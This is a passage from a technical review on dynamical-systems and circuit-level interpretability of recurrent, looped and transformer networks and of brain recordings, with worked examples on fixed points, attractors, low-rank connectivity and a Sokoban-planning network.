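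| Loops | Stays the same | Constant size | Possible if the input stays constant |

### Following the state from layer to layer

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers, as a trajectory. For each of 1,000 text samples, they recorded the last token's state before attention and before the MLP in each layer, which gave 64 successive states of 4,096 numbers. Most units' values were strongly correlated from one state to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Some of this correlation would be present without training, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. The state also moved further per step in later layers.

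Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's activation against its gradient, the rate at which it changes across layers. The units circled 10.74 times on average, or about once every six steps, but the average fell to about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled. They compare this to an unstable periodic orbit. But any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls will circle in this plot, because the point moves right while the gradient is positive and left while it is negative. A periodic orbit is also a loop that a fixed rule would keep repeating, but here the rule changes at every step.

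Their perturbation test is more informative. They moved the state to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, ran the remaining layers, and compared the result with the undisturbed trajectory. After a move at layers 7, 15 or 23, the state tended to return towards that trajectory. After a move at layer 0, it often ended far away, and the effect was even larger at layer 31, where little of the network remains for recovery. Recovery was best in the middle layers, although the abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower ones. The test used a single prompt and moved the state only within one plane, so it can't show how the model responds to disturbances in the other 4,094 dimensions.

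A sequence of different layers can shrink disturbances and return the state to its trajectory without a fixed point. One could measure this by multiplying the layers' Jacobians together, but the eigenvalues of each Jacobian would not be enough. For example, the matrices with rows (0, 2), (0, 0) and rows (0, 0), (2, 0) both have only zero eigenvalues. Applying either one twice erases any displacement, but applying one after the other can make a displacement four times as large.

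*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) examines how much the motion between layers reveals about whether an answer is correct. It builds on a detector that uses only displacements, the differences between states at successive layers. Subtracting the states removes much of the information about an answer's wording, which helps the detector transfer to new kinds of question. But it also removes the state in which the change occurred, and the paper argues that motion therefore "under-determines the computation".

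The one-unit memory with w = 2 has the same ambiguity. Its velocity is about 0.10 both at x = 0.1, where the state is leaving an unstable point, and at x = 1.79, where it is close to settling at an attractor.

The paper's own detector adds two limited descriptions of location. One assigns the state to one of 128 regions, and the other keeps the state's direction at six middle-to-late layers. After training on one set of science questions, the detector averaged 75.2 per cent accuracy on seven other benchmarks. The motion-only detector averaged 63.2 per cent, and a linear classifier that read the state at one layer averaged 64.1 per cent. Making the motion-only detector four times as wide did not close the gap. The result supports the warning about motion, but it does not show how the language model arrives at an answer, because the detector only chooses between answers it is given.

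### Measuring activity from token to token

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, treated each generated token as a time step. They recorded 128 units in GPT-2-medium, an older language model, while it generated 256 tokens, and applied two measures from research on brain recordings: how long fluctuations remain correlated, and how much the synchrony between units varies. An index combining the two was higher when the model responded to reasoning prompts than when it repeated a phrase, sampled words almost at random, or ran with damaged upper layers.

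This study uses the terms of dynamical systems but doesn't define a rule whose fixed points one could find. The index's target degree of correlation comes from recordings of awake human brains. The damage was in blocks 20 to 23, but the recordings came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Later blocks can affect earlier ones only through the words the model has already written, so an undamaged model reading the same text would have had the same activity in the recorded blocks. The index may therefore reflect differences in the text as much as differences in how the model computes.

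### One block, repeated

If a looped model repeats layers A and B from the first example as a block, each loop turns h into 0.25h + 3.5. Together, the two layers have a fixed point at about 4.67. Layer A turns this into 3.33, and layer B turns it back into 4.67, so the state settles into a cycle in which each layer always produces the same value. Each loop reduces the distance from this cycle to a quarter of its previous size.

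Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found such cycles in three of four language models. They gave the models 256 mathematics problems, ran 128 loops, and measured how far each layer's output in each loop was from its output in the last loop. Huginn-0125, Parcae 770M and a version of Llama converted to use loops converged quickly, but Ouro 1.4B kept drifting. A small minority of tokens showed other long-run behaviour, such as orbits.

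The three models that converged add a representation of the prompt to the state at every loop, a step called input injection. The prompt then acts like the constant input to an RNN, so each prompt has its own fixed point. Ouro receives the prompt only at the start. Blayney and colleagues tested this difference in untrained 12-layer models. None of the designs was stable until they added input injection, which stabilized most of them, although Ouro's way of normalizing the state remained unstable.

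The state of one untrained design grew without limit, but it appeared to converge because the researchers compared only the direction of successive states. For example, a state that moves through (1, 1), (10, 1) and (100, 1) changes direction less at each step, even though it keeps growing.

For models that don't normalize the state between layers, the update has the form

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R(x(t), e)

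where e is the prompt's representation, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything nonlinear. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix, so the linear part leaves every displacement as it is. With injection, the largest eigenvalue of A had a magnitude of 0.48 in the converted Llama and about 0.5 in two similar models. These numbers do not establish stability by themselves, because the full Jacobian also includes the derivative of R.

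A controlled experiment gives better evidence that A matters. The researchers trained small versions of Parcae with A replaced by a single number ρ, using 8 loops on average and at most 16, and then ran them for up to 128 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the state and prediction quality remained steady, but with ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions became worse beyond the number of loops used in training.

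The researchers also compared the layers in a loop with those in ordinary transformers, where attention spreads over many tokens in some layers and concentrates on a few in others. In every loop, Ouro went through a sequence similar to that of the Llama models. The converted Llama kept the middle stages of the original model in its loop, and Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with a single pass. Huginn resembled no known ordinary transformer. Where the state converges, each layer's attention pattern must also settle, because it can change by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, as Blayney and colleagues prove.

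Once the state has converged, further loops repeat the same operations without changing the result, so any progress on a problem must happen before then. In Huginn, for instance, a linear classifier's accuracy at reading answers to science questions from the state rose for about ten loops and then levelled off. The fixed point shows where the computation ends, while its stages come from separate measurements of attention and accuracy. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether convergence helps or restricts reasoning.

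### Stopping at an equilibrium

Some models have an equilibrium built into their design. An implicit model defines its state as a solution of z* = F(z*, x), where x is the input, and can find it with an equation solver instead of repeating F. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) describes several recent reasoning models that use this idea. Attractor Models solve for the equilibrium, while Equilibrium Reasoners learn attractors that correspond to valid solutions. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) repeats its block until the state nearly stops changing before answering.

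Park and Rusch searched for fixed points in several models trained on difficult Sudoku puzzles. For FPRM, they found a fixed point that encoded the correct solution in 90.4 per cent of puzzles. For the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which was not designed around an equilibrium, the figure was 55.2 per cent. FPRM stopped at a wrong solution in 8.9 per cent of puzzles, so settling does not guarantee a correct answer.

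The researchers then computed the Jacobian at correct solutions, as Sussillo and Barak did for RNNs. In FPRM, the slowest pattern often had a negative eigenvalue close to −1, so the state jumped from one side of the solution to the other at each step. In HRM it had a pair of complex eigenvalues, and the state spiralled inward. A slow pattern can delay the rest of the state too, as in this example:

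u(t+1) = −0.95·u(t)

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + 0.3·u(t)

If e starts at 1 and u at 0, e falls below 0.01 after 7 steps. If u also starts at 1, its oscillation keeps feeding into e, and the size of e stays above 0.01 until step 60.

To test whether this happens in the trained models, Park and Rusch took a state close to the solution and measured how much of the slow pattern it contained, using the pattern's left eigenvectors. They halved or removed that component, left everything else unchanged, and let the original model continue. The Jacobian accurately predicted both the response of the rest of the state and the number of steps saved, without any fitting to the later trajectory. In FPRM, removing the slow pattern shortened settling by about a quarter. An analysis of an RNN should pass this kind of quantitative test.

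The result applies only near the solution, after most of the reasoning is over. When the researchers kept suppressing the oscillation in FPRM before its answer had settled, performance fell. Oscillation can therefore help the model find the answer and later delay it from stopping.

Park and Rusch's own model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), can rotate each token's state in certain ways without affecting the answer, and its stopping test ignores these rotations. On Sudoku it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. It stopped within the time limit on 98 per cent of puzzles, and 99.9 per cent of those answers were correct. On mazes with a single solution, it took a median of 42 steps, compared with FPRM's 36. A convergence test that counts motion with no effect on the output can therefore keep a model running after its answer has settled.

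### A fixed point that moves at every tick

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) is a recurrent network that processes an image over a set number of steps, called ticks. At each tick it selects where to attend, updates its neurons, and adds their joint activity to a memory, which it uses to produce its answer. The memory also influences the next tick, so the rule that updates the neurons keeps changing.

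Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, dealt with this by freezing the memory and recent history at a chosen tick and applying the resulting rule repeatedly. He used a CTM with 4,096 neurons and 50 ticks, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The state converged to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. Every fixed point was attracting, because all eigenvalues had a magnitude below one, with a median of 0.15 for the largest. Restarting from 3,456 other states always led to the same point as before, so he found no other fixed point.

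The real network takes only one step before the memory changes and the fixed point moves. Its state was on average 5.9 units from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one, so it trails the fixed point by one tick.

A simple calculation shows that this delay is to be expected. Suppose a fixed point moves by 1 at each tick, and each step reduces the state's distance from it to 15 per cent. The distance from the current fixed point then settles at 1/(1 − 0.15), or about 1.18, and the distance from the previous one at 0.18. The ratio is 6.7, close to the sevenfold difference in the CTM. Hannagan also attributes the delay largely to the strong attraction. The attraction does not explain how far or in which direction the fixed point moves.

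The attraction itself does not come from training. The largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.05 in an untrained CTM, 0.24 when Hannagan combined randomly initialized recurrent weights with the trained image-processing layers, and 0.15 in the fully trained network. Blayney and colleagues' random models with input injection were also stable, so stability in a trained network does not by itself show that the network learned to form attractors.

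Training did make the CTM's Jacobians much more non-normal. The largest factor by which one step could stretch a displacement was typically about 23 times the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue, compared with about 7 times in the network with random recurrent weights. The stretch factor itself had a median of 3.2 in the trained CTM, so some disturbances grew before they decayed, whereas every displacement shrank immediately in the fully untrained CTM. Hannagan does not know what this growth contributes to the task. He tested whether it explains the waves of activity that travel through the CTM's neurons and found that it does not.

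The fixed points contain some information about the image. A linear classifier using the fixed point at the first tick correctly identified which of 50 classes an image belonged to 82 per cent of the time. But most of the fixed point's path is the same for all images, and the CTM reads its answer from the memory, which combines many states. When Hannagan held the neurons' state constant after the fourth tick and let the memory keep accumulating it, the network became more confident while its accuracy fell from 73 to 28 per cent. The answer therefore depends on the path, and freezing the memory leaves out the process that moves the fixed point along that path. These results come from one trained network and one task.

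### Finding the steps of an algorithm

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studies a task whose intermediate steps are all known. The model reads a shuffled list of links that join 16 numbered nodes into a ring, and must report which node is reached after a given number of hops from a starting node. In one example, the path starts at node 3, passes through 11, 6 and 2, and ends at 9.

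A looped transformer that repeated a block of four layers eight times learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary transformer with 32 different layers never learned it with the same settings, but did in four of five runs with a lower learning rate. The researchers trained linear classifiers to read each intermediate node from the state. In most runs, the looped model advanced by about one node per loop. A looped model with only four loops advanced by several nodes per loop. In the ordinary transformer that had learned the task, the classifiers usually couldn't read any intermediate node until about layer 25, and then could read all of them within a few layers.

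The models also use these intermediate states. The researchers replaced a model's state during one problem with its state from another problem that had the same ring but a different starting node. When they swapped states after the second loop, two of the three models always completed the other problem's walk and gave its answer. The third did so for swaps from the sixth loop onward.

A search for fixed points would not have revealed this procedure. For example, a program's state could be the current node and the number of hops left. While hops remain, the program moves to the next node and subtracts one from the count, so it goes from (3, 4) to (11, 3), (6, 2), (2, 1) and (9, 0), where it stops. Its fixed points are the 16 states with no hops left. A program that jumped directly from (3, 4) to (9, 0) would have the same fixed points, so they identify the possible answers but not the steps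 used to reach them.

The models in this study also add a different learned vector to the state before each loop, so strictly speaking their rule changes from loop to loop. Sesodia and colleagues did not search for fixed points or test whether the state converges. Convergence is well documented in other looped models, but none of these studies uses a model's fixed points to explain how it solves a problem. Park and Rusch come closest to the original use of the method, and they predict how quickly a model settles once it is near the solution.

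There is less evidence that models trained on ordinary text perform one step per loop. Sesodia and colleagues cite earlier work in which Lu and colleagues decoded Huginn's state during its loops and found little sign of this pattern, although Huginn does converge. The decoding may have missed intermediate results that a trained classifier would find. Huginn was also trained with a random number of loops, which may have kept it from learning to perform particular steps in particular loops.

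## Do dynamical descriptions compete with features and circuits?

Sesodia and colleagues explained a looped transformer by the node it represents after each loop, without needing fixed points. Sussillo and Barak explained the flip-flop network by its attractors and saddles, and hardly mentioned individual units. Whether these two kinds of account compete depends on what an explanation has to contain, which neuroscientists and philosophers disagreed about long before looped transformers existed.

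### Connections or state spaces

The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing signals from one neuron to the next. On this view, explaining behaviour means identifying the neurons involved, what each does with its input, and which others it connects to, so a trajectory through state space only describes the activity that needs explaining.

The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, whose model networks store memories as attractors. It explains behaviour by the population's state space and how activity moves through it. Neurons and wiring explain the shape of the space, and the shape explains the behaviour. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* takes this view, attributing computation to attracting structures even where single neurons can't be interpreted on their own. The related population doctrine, summarized in *Ramping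 dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior*, holds that the essential unit of computation in the brain is population activity, not the single neuron.

The two sides debated at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN), which announced the event in *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023). The organizers and speakers included David Barack, John Krakauer and Tatiana Engel.

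Hopfieldians point out that researchers find much the same trajectories whichever neurons they sample, so no particular neuron seems essential. Mixed selectivity also supports their view, because it leaves single neurons without a clear label. They also consider their view more general, because a circuit of dedicated neurons moves through a state space too, while a computation spread over thousands of cells may have no useful diagram of nodes and arrows.

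If every system has a state-space description, having one does not show how the system works. For example, Kalidindi and colleagues reproduced motor cortex's rotations in networks with and without recurrent connections, so the rotations alone do not show whether a network relies on recurrence.

Population activity usually stays near a surface in state space, called a neural manifold. In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) argue that manifolds are purely descriptive and can't generate testable predictions until researchers link them to causal mechanisms. This objection is fair for a manifold, which is just the set of states that activity visits, but too strong for an attractor, which also implies how activity will respond to a perturbation. Inagaki and colleagues tested such a prediction in mouse premotor cortex without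 knowing which neurons connect to which.

Philosophers have debated the same issue more generally. In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a dynamical model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of a mechanism, and its equations to causal relations among them. By their standard, a fitted flow field with no such correspondence predicts a network's activity without explaining it, just as a tide table predicts high water without explaining it.

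Defenders of dynamical explanation reply that we sometimes want to know why different mechanisms behave alike. Lauren Ross discusses neurons that can fire arbitrarily slowly when their input is just above threshold. These neurons have different ion channels, but near the threshold they all reduce to the same simple equation. The equation contains a ghost of the kind that Sussillo and Barak described, so the time between spikes grows as 1/√a as a, the input above threshold, shrinks. A list of one cell's channels would explain how that cell fires, but the reduction explains why all the cells follow this law, by showing which of their differences do not matter.

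### One memory, three descriptions

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how much the descriptions overlap. Take 100 units that follow

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij·tanh(x_j)

with the connection matrix J = m·nᵀ/N, where N = 100, every entry of m is 1 and every entry of n is 2. Each connection then has a weight of 0.02. Recurrent input always points along m, so any other part of the state decays as e^(−t). Once the state lies along m, we can write it as x = κm, and the 100 equations reduce to one:

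dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N)·Σ_j n_j·tanh(κ) = −κ + 2·tanh(κ)

This is the one-unit memory again, with stable states near ±1.915.

In a feature account, the direction m represents the stored bit. In a circuit account, the network reads its own activity with the weights n and writes the result back along m. In a dynamical account, the network has two attractors with a boundary at κ = 0. The table shows what each account contributes when someone intervenes on the network.

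| Intervention | Feature | Circuit | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence 25 units | The other 75 still carry the bit | Feedback falls from 2 to 1.5 | With feedback of 1.5, attractors lie at ±1.29 |
| Halve every weight | No prediction | Feedback falls from 2 to 1 | With feedback of 1, activity fades to zero |
| Push by 1 along m from −1.915 | Reading changes to −0.915 | Feedback acts on the new state | State returns to −1.915 |
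| Push by 2 along m from −1.915 | Reading changes to 0.085 | Feedback acts on the new state | State moves to +1.915 |

We can tell from the feature where to read the memory, but not how long the memory will last. We can use the attractors to predict the effect of pushing the network's state, but silencing units or changing weights alters the equation that determines the attractors. To predict the effect of those changes, we have to get the new equation from the circuit and solve it. Making all four predictions therefore requires both the circuit and the dynamics.

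If all of n's weight is moved to the first unit, so that n = (200, 0, …, 0), the sum in the equation for κ is unchanged, and so are the two attractors and the activity of every unit during normal operation. But unit 1 now sustains the memory alone and drives the other 99. Silencing unit 1 destroys the memory, whereas silencing one unit of the original network moves the attractors only from ±1.915 to ±1.892.

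Neither recording undisturbed activity along m nor pushing the state along m can distinguish these networks, but pushing unit 1 alone can. If the state is at −1.915, raising unit 1 by 2 switches the second network's memory. In the first network, the same push changes the average activity by only 0.02, and the effect soon fades. Whether single units are incidental therefore depends on the particular network and can't be determined from the state space of κ alone.

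### Which weights do the work?

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic developed the theory behind such examples in 2018, for networks whose connections include a low-rank part. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic turn the theory into a fitting method, LINT, which finds a low-rank network that reproduces given trajectories. Without noise, the activity of a rank-R network occupies at most R dimensions plus one for each input. In Mante's context task, which has two stimulus inputs and two context cues, the activity of a rank-1 network therefore occupies at most five dimensions.

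To check the method, Valente and colleagues generated activity from low-rank networks of 512 units with known weights and fitted it with LINT. For the context task, the inferred weights correlated only 0.57 with the true ones, even though the fitted network reproduced the trajectories well (R² of 0.91). This happened because the dynamics depend on n only through its overlap with m and the input vectors. When they removed the part of n that doesn't overlap with these vectors from both networks, the correlation rose to 0.99. Recovery was less complete on a task that required comparing two successive stimuli, where the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

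The two memories above show that the removed part can matter. The second network's n differs from the first's only by a component that has no overlap with m, so removing that component turns the second network into the first. The component has no effect on undisturbed activity, but it determines the outcome when someone silences unit 1.

Valente and colleagues then applied LINT to ordinary networks, trained without a limit on rank. Rank-1 networks reproduced the activity of networks trained on the context task, and they also did the task when connected to the original output weights. Keeping only the largest components of the original weight matrix required rank 4 or 5 for comparable accuracy, and a much higher rank under some training settings. When the task was to recall the K-th most recent pulse in a series, the rank LINT needed rose in proportion to K, so a small rank is enough only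 for some tasks.

In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues kept the original weights and asked how many of them a network needs. They trained 20 networks of 100 units on the context task and 20 on generating sine waves. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in activity, but the weight matrices were high-dimensional. One network trained on the context task needed 88 of the 100 principal components of its weights to maintain its performance. Performance also did not improve steadily as components were added. With 60 components, the network handled two kinds of trial correctly, but adding the 61st made it give the same choice for both.

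The failure began with a small change in the dynamics near the start of the trial, which sent the trajectory towards the wrong end point. Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on local dynamics. To remove a direction a (a unit vector) from the output side of the weight matrix W, they used

Ŵ = W − a·aᵀW

and then measured how far the next state moved from where the full network would have gone. At a state with firing rates r, the difference is proportional to the size of aᵀWr. It is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input at that moment. These "operative dimensions" therefore collect the directions of recurrent input that the network uses along its trajectories.

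Fifteen such dimensions were enough for the context task and 29 for the sine waves. For the input side of the matrix, the numbers were 27 and 41. Dimensions chosen at random locations in state space worked much worse. A large weight can have no effect if the activity pattern it responds to never occurs, and only the trajectories show which patterns occur. The state-space description therefore helps to find the circuit here. But the dimensions come from trajectories in the trained task, so weights that seem to have no effect might matter for unusual inputs.

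The figures of 1 and 15 for the same task do not conflict, because LINT fits new weights that generate the same activity, while Krause and colleagues kept part of the trained weights.

### Circuits whose nodes are patterns

In the fruit fly, researchers have found both the manifold and the wiring. The fly tracks its heading with neurons arranged in a ring, and a single bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. If an experimenter uses light to create a second bump, the first disappears. Theorists had proposed a circuit for this behaviour over 20 years before the anatomy was known. In their model, neighbouring cells excite one another, inhibition prevents a second bump, and "rotation cells" shift the bump through connections offset to one side. Langdon and colleagues describe how reconstructions of the fly's wiring confirmed this mechanism, including the offset connections, and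 revealed more cell types than the simple models contained.

Mice also have a ring manifold for heading, but the cells that form it are scattered, with no known ring in their arrangement. In models, such a manifold can arise from local excitation or from structured inhibition between head-direction and rotation cells. Finding the manifold therefore narrows the possible mechanisms but doesn't identify which one produces it.

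Langdon and colleagues suggest that the nodes of a circuit can be patterns of activity when they are not single cells. Suppose a small circuit with state x follows dx/dt = Ax. To spread it over a large population y, let y = Qx, where the columns of Q are patterns of unit length at right angles to one another. The population then follows

dy/dt = Jy, with J = QAQᵀ

so a connection of strength A_ij from node j to node i becomes a whole set of connections, A_ij times the outer product of pattern i and pattern j.

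A network of four neurons can show the effect. Let the pattern for colour be (½, ½, ½, ½) and the pattern for context (½, −½, ½, −½), and let context inhibit colour with strength −1. The connection matrix then has four identical rows, (−¼, ¼, −¼, ¼). Neurons 1 and 3 inhibit all four neurons, neurons 2 and 4 excite all four, and none of them is a "context neuron". Yet activity in the context pattern reduces activity in the colour pattern, as the arrow in the small circuit indicates.

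Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fit a nonlinear version of this model to neural responses, inferring the small circuit and its embedding together. They applied it to RNNs trained on a context-dependent decision task. In the circuit they found, the representation of context inhibits the response to the irrelevant stimulus. They then changed the large network's weights in patterns corresponding to connections in the small circuit, and the network's behaviour changed as they had predicted from the circuit.

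This test meets Kaplan and Craver's condition, because the model's arrows correspond to causes in the network. It also gives Hopfieldians much of what they want, since the parts are directions in state space and no single neuron needs a named role. Langdon and colleagues warn that if a large network solves a task in a way that has no small equivalent, no latent circuit will reproduce its activity well.

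### Is irrelevant input suppressed or merely unread?

Mante and colleagues found irrelevant motion signals in the prefrontal cortex and proposed that the dynamics there cancel their lasting effect, whereas Langdon and Engel's circuit suppresses the response to the irrelevant stimulus. This disagreement is partly a matter of description. Pagan and colleagues pointed out that inhibition lowering the slope of a unit's response changes the selection vector in one set of coordinates and the effective input in another.

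But the size of the response to irrelevant stimuli is a matter of fact, and different methods can give different answers even for an artificial network. Langdon and colleagues report that regression and the latent circuit model led to contradictory conclusions about irrelevant stimuli in trained RNNs. Perturbing the network confirmed only the representations found by the latent circuit model.

A two-neuron example shows one way this could happen. Neuron 1 follows the colour signal c in both contexts but does not affect the choice. Neuron 2 passes colour on to the choice, and its activity is c when colour is relevant and 0.1c when it is not. Regression over both contexts gives average coefficients of 1 and 0.55. Along the direction defined by these coefficients, irrelevant colour is still 68 per cent as strong as relevant colour, so it looks barely suppressed, even though the colour signal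 reaching the choice has fallen to 10 per cent of its strength when relevant. The regression correctly shows that the population still carries colour, but not how much of it reaches the choice.

Weakening the inhibition from context would distinguish the two accounts. Irrelevant colour should then begin to influence choices if the network normally suppresses it, whereas a network that simply does not read out the colour signal has no such inhibition to weaken. Langdon and Engel were able to test this in an RNN because they could edit its weights. Langdon and colleagues consider patterned changes to connections in animals out of reach for now, though patterned stimulation of activity is becoming feasible.

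### Do cell classes matter?

If each neuron responds to a random mixture of variables, it should make little difference which neurons an experimenter silences. Mante's recordings seemed consistent with this, because neurons that responded to only one variable did not form a separate group. Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) found that low-rank networks needed distinct subpopulations for tasks that require flexible responses to the same input, but not for simpler tasks.

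The reason is each unit's gain, the slope of its response. A tanh unit has a gain of 1 at an input of zero and about 0.18 at 1.5. Suppose a context cue moves every unit from zero to 1.5. Motion and colour signals both shrink to about 18 per cent of their original size, so their ratio stays the same. To favour motion, the cue has to lower the gain of units that carry colour without lowering the gain of those that carry motion. This requires at least two groups of units with different combinations of cue and stimulus weights.

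Valente and colleagues found this arrangement in ordinary networks trained on the context task. They fitted a rank-1 network to a trained network and grouped the rank-1 network's units by their connections. Two groups had strong weights from the context cues, and each cue changed the gains of the two groups in opposite directions. The original network's input weights did not reveal these groups, but silencing the same units in that network gave results that supported the mechanism.

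These were tanh networks, the kind in which Driscoll and colleagues had found no clear groups of units. The two studies used different tasks and also grouped units differently, Driscoll and colleagues by how the units' activity varied and Valente and colleagues by their inferred connections. A population whose tuning looks unstructured can therefore still contain classes of units with different roles.

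When Valente and colleagues fitted LINT to Mante's monkey recordings, a rank-1 network captured most aspects of the dynamics, and a small proportion of the recorded neurons appeared to support the computation. This goes against the idea that all neurons are interchangeable, but it comes from a fitted model. Rank-1 fits to simulated networks stayed accurate when LINT was given data from as little as 1 per cent of the units. However, Qian and colleagues showed that low-rank models fitted to partial recordings can have attractors that the circuit lacks. Comparing the effect of silencing the neurons that the fit identifies with that of silencing an equal number of others would test the claim directly.

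### Does a direction keep its meaning?

A feature account usually assigns a variable to a fixed direction. Suppose instead that a network stores a value v in two units and rotates it:

x(t) = v·(cos ωt, sin ωt)

At the start, the first unit's activity equals v. A quarter of a cycle later it is zero, and after half a cycle it is −v. The memory is intact throughout, so a separate decoder trained at each moment would recover it perfectly. A decoder trained only at the start would fail after a quarter of a cycle and give the opposite value after half a cycle. One dynamical rule describes the whole period, but a description in terms of features has to use a direction that changes over time.

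Langdon and colleagues report that only about 5 to 10 per cent of neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex fire steadily while the animal holds something in working memory. The rest vary over time in complicated ways. Yet when monkeys had to remember a location on a circle, the population activity contained a subspace in which the locations formed a stable ring, and the changes over time took place at right angles to that subspace. The same directions in population activity therefore continued to encode the location.

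*Stable Neural Population Dynamics in the Regression Subspace* also supports stability. It uses regression on single-neuron activity to define the state space, and finds similar population dynamics in different brain regions and tasks. The choice of subspace may partly explain why its result differs from those of earlier studies, since regression captures activity related to the task parameters and leaves out other changes.

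Directions may not stay fixed in other tasks. Preferred directions in the motor cortex change between preparation and movement, and some of the alternative networks described earlier store information in directions that change over time. Training a decoder at one moment and testing it at another shows whether the readable direction has changed. Testing whether the network itself reads a fixed direction requires pushing the state along that direction at several moments and comparing the effects.

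### A planner made of channels and kernels

Researchers who study artificial networks have a similar dispute, but they divide along different lines. The features-and-circuits programme combines features spread over many units, which suit Hopfieldians, with the weighted connections that Sherringtonians require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the programme's roots to earlier research, including work on recurrent networks. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used PCA to plot the path of a network's hidden state as it processed a sentence, and other researchers in the 1990s extracted simple state machines from trained RNNs.

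In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) use features and circuits to explain a large part of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In an earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation of its plan that predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute.

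The network has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations laid over the board. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand. They counted 59 "path channels", in which strong activation at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. For example, one channel might mark the squares where a box will move right.

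To test the labels, they blocked chosen channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Blocking the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the path group is larger, they also blocked 37 path channels chosen at random, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. They also edited channels to make the player take a different action. Editing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for directions found by trained classifiers. Editing the player-movement channels worked in only 53.2 per cent, partly because these channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

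The plan grows through small grids of weights, called kernels, that connect each square to its neighbours and are the same everywhere on the board. Some kernels activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Others extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target, and weaker kernels let the path turn. Walls produce negative activation, which stops the extension and can spread back along a path that leads nowhere. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

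This explanation applies to puzzles in general, because the kernels are the same for every square of every board. A fixed-point search would have to treat each puzzle as a new input, and would find at most the plans the network settles on for that puzzle.

Dynamics still affect whether a plan survives. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the path-extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilized longer paths. To see why this could help, suppose each square passes 80 per cent of its activation to the next. About 11 per cent remains after 10 squares, but only about 0.01 per cent after 40. Multiplying the kernels by 1.4 raises the factor from 0.8 to 1.12, so the signal no longer dies out, and it stops growing when the units saturate. The one-unit memory has the same kind of threshold, where feedback becomes strong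 enough to overcome decay. The researchers found which weights to change by studying the circuit, but the reason for changing them has to do with stability.

The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear label. Path channels and extension kernels also appeared in four other networks trained from different starting weights. Sokoban may be an especially favourable case, because the network's architecture gives every channel a map of the board. The units of an ordinary RNN have no such layout, so a researcher would have to find the directions before interpreting any connections.

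### Features that curve

A feature can be a loop of states rather than a straight direction. Suppose eight neurons represent an angle, and each fires only when the angle falls in its own 45-degree sector. The angle is a single variable, and the eight states form a closed loop. But no two states share an active neuron, so they are all at right angles to one another. PCA therefore finds seven equally important dimensions, and the first two components capture only 29 per cent of the variance. If the neurons had cosine tuning instead, the loop would be a circle in a plane, and two components would capture all the variance.

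*Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that two broad families of codes often seen in the brain produce strongly curved shapes, which common linear methods would miss completely. A list of seven or eight directions describes the example above correctly, but doesn't show that they belong to one variable. The curve shows how they are connected. The curvature also matters for experiments, because pushing the state far in a straight line would take it off the curve and into patterns that the network never normally produces.

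For sensory variables, the tuning curves of single neurons jointly define the shape of the population's activity. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* extends this principle to decisions. An earlier version, *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex*, reports that neurons in monkey premotor cortex fire in very different ways because each has its own tuning to one shared decision variable. Its model infers the tuning and the dynamics of that variable together. The inferred dynamics suggested an attractor mechanism like those in circuit models, rather than the steady ramping or jumps of the usual models.

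In this account, tuning describes how each neuron's activity reflects the decision variable, and the dynamics describe how that variable changes, so neither description could replace the other. But the attractor comes from a model of recorded activity, so the earlier warnings about fitted models apply, and no one has yet identified a circuit that could produce it.

### When two accounts are the same account

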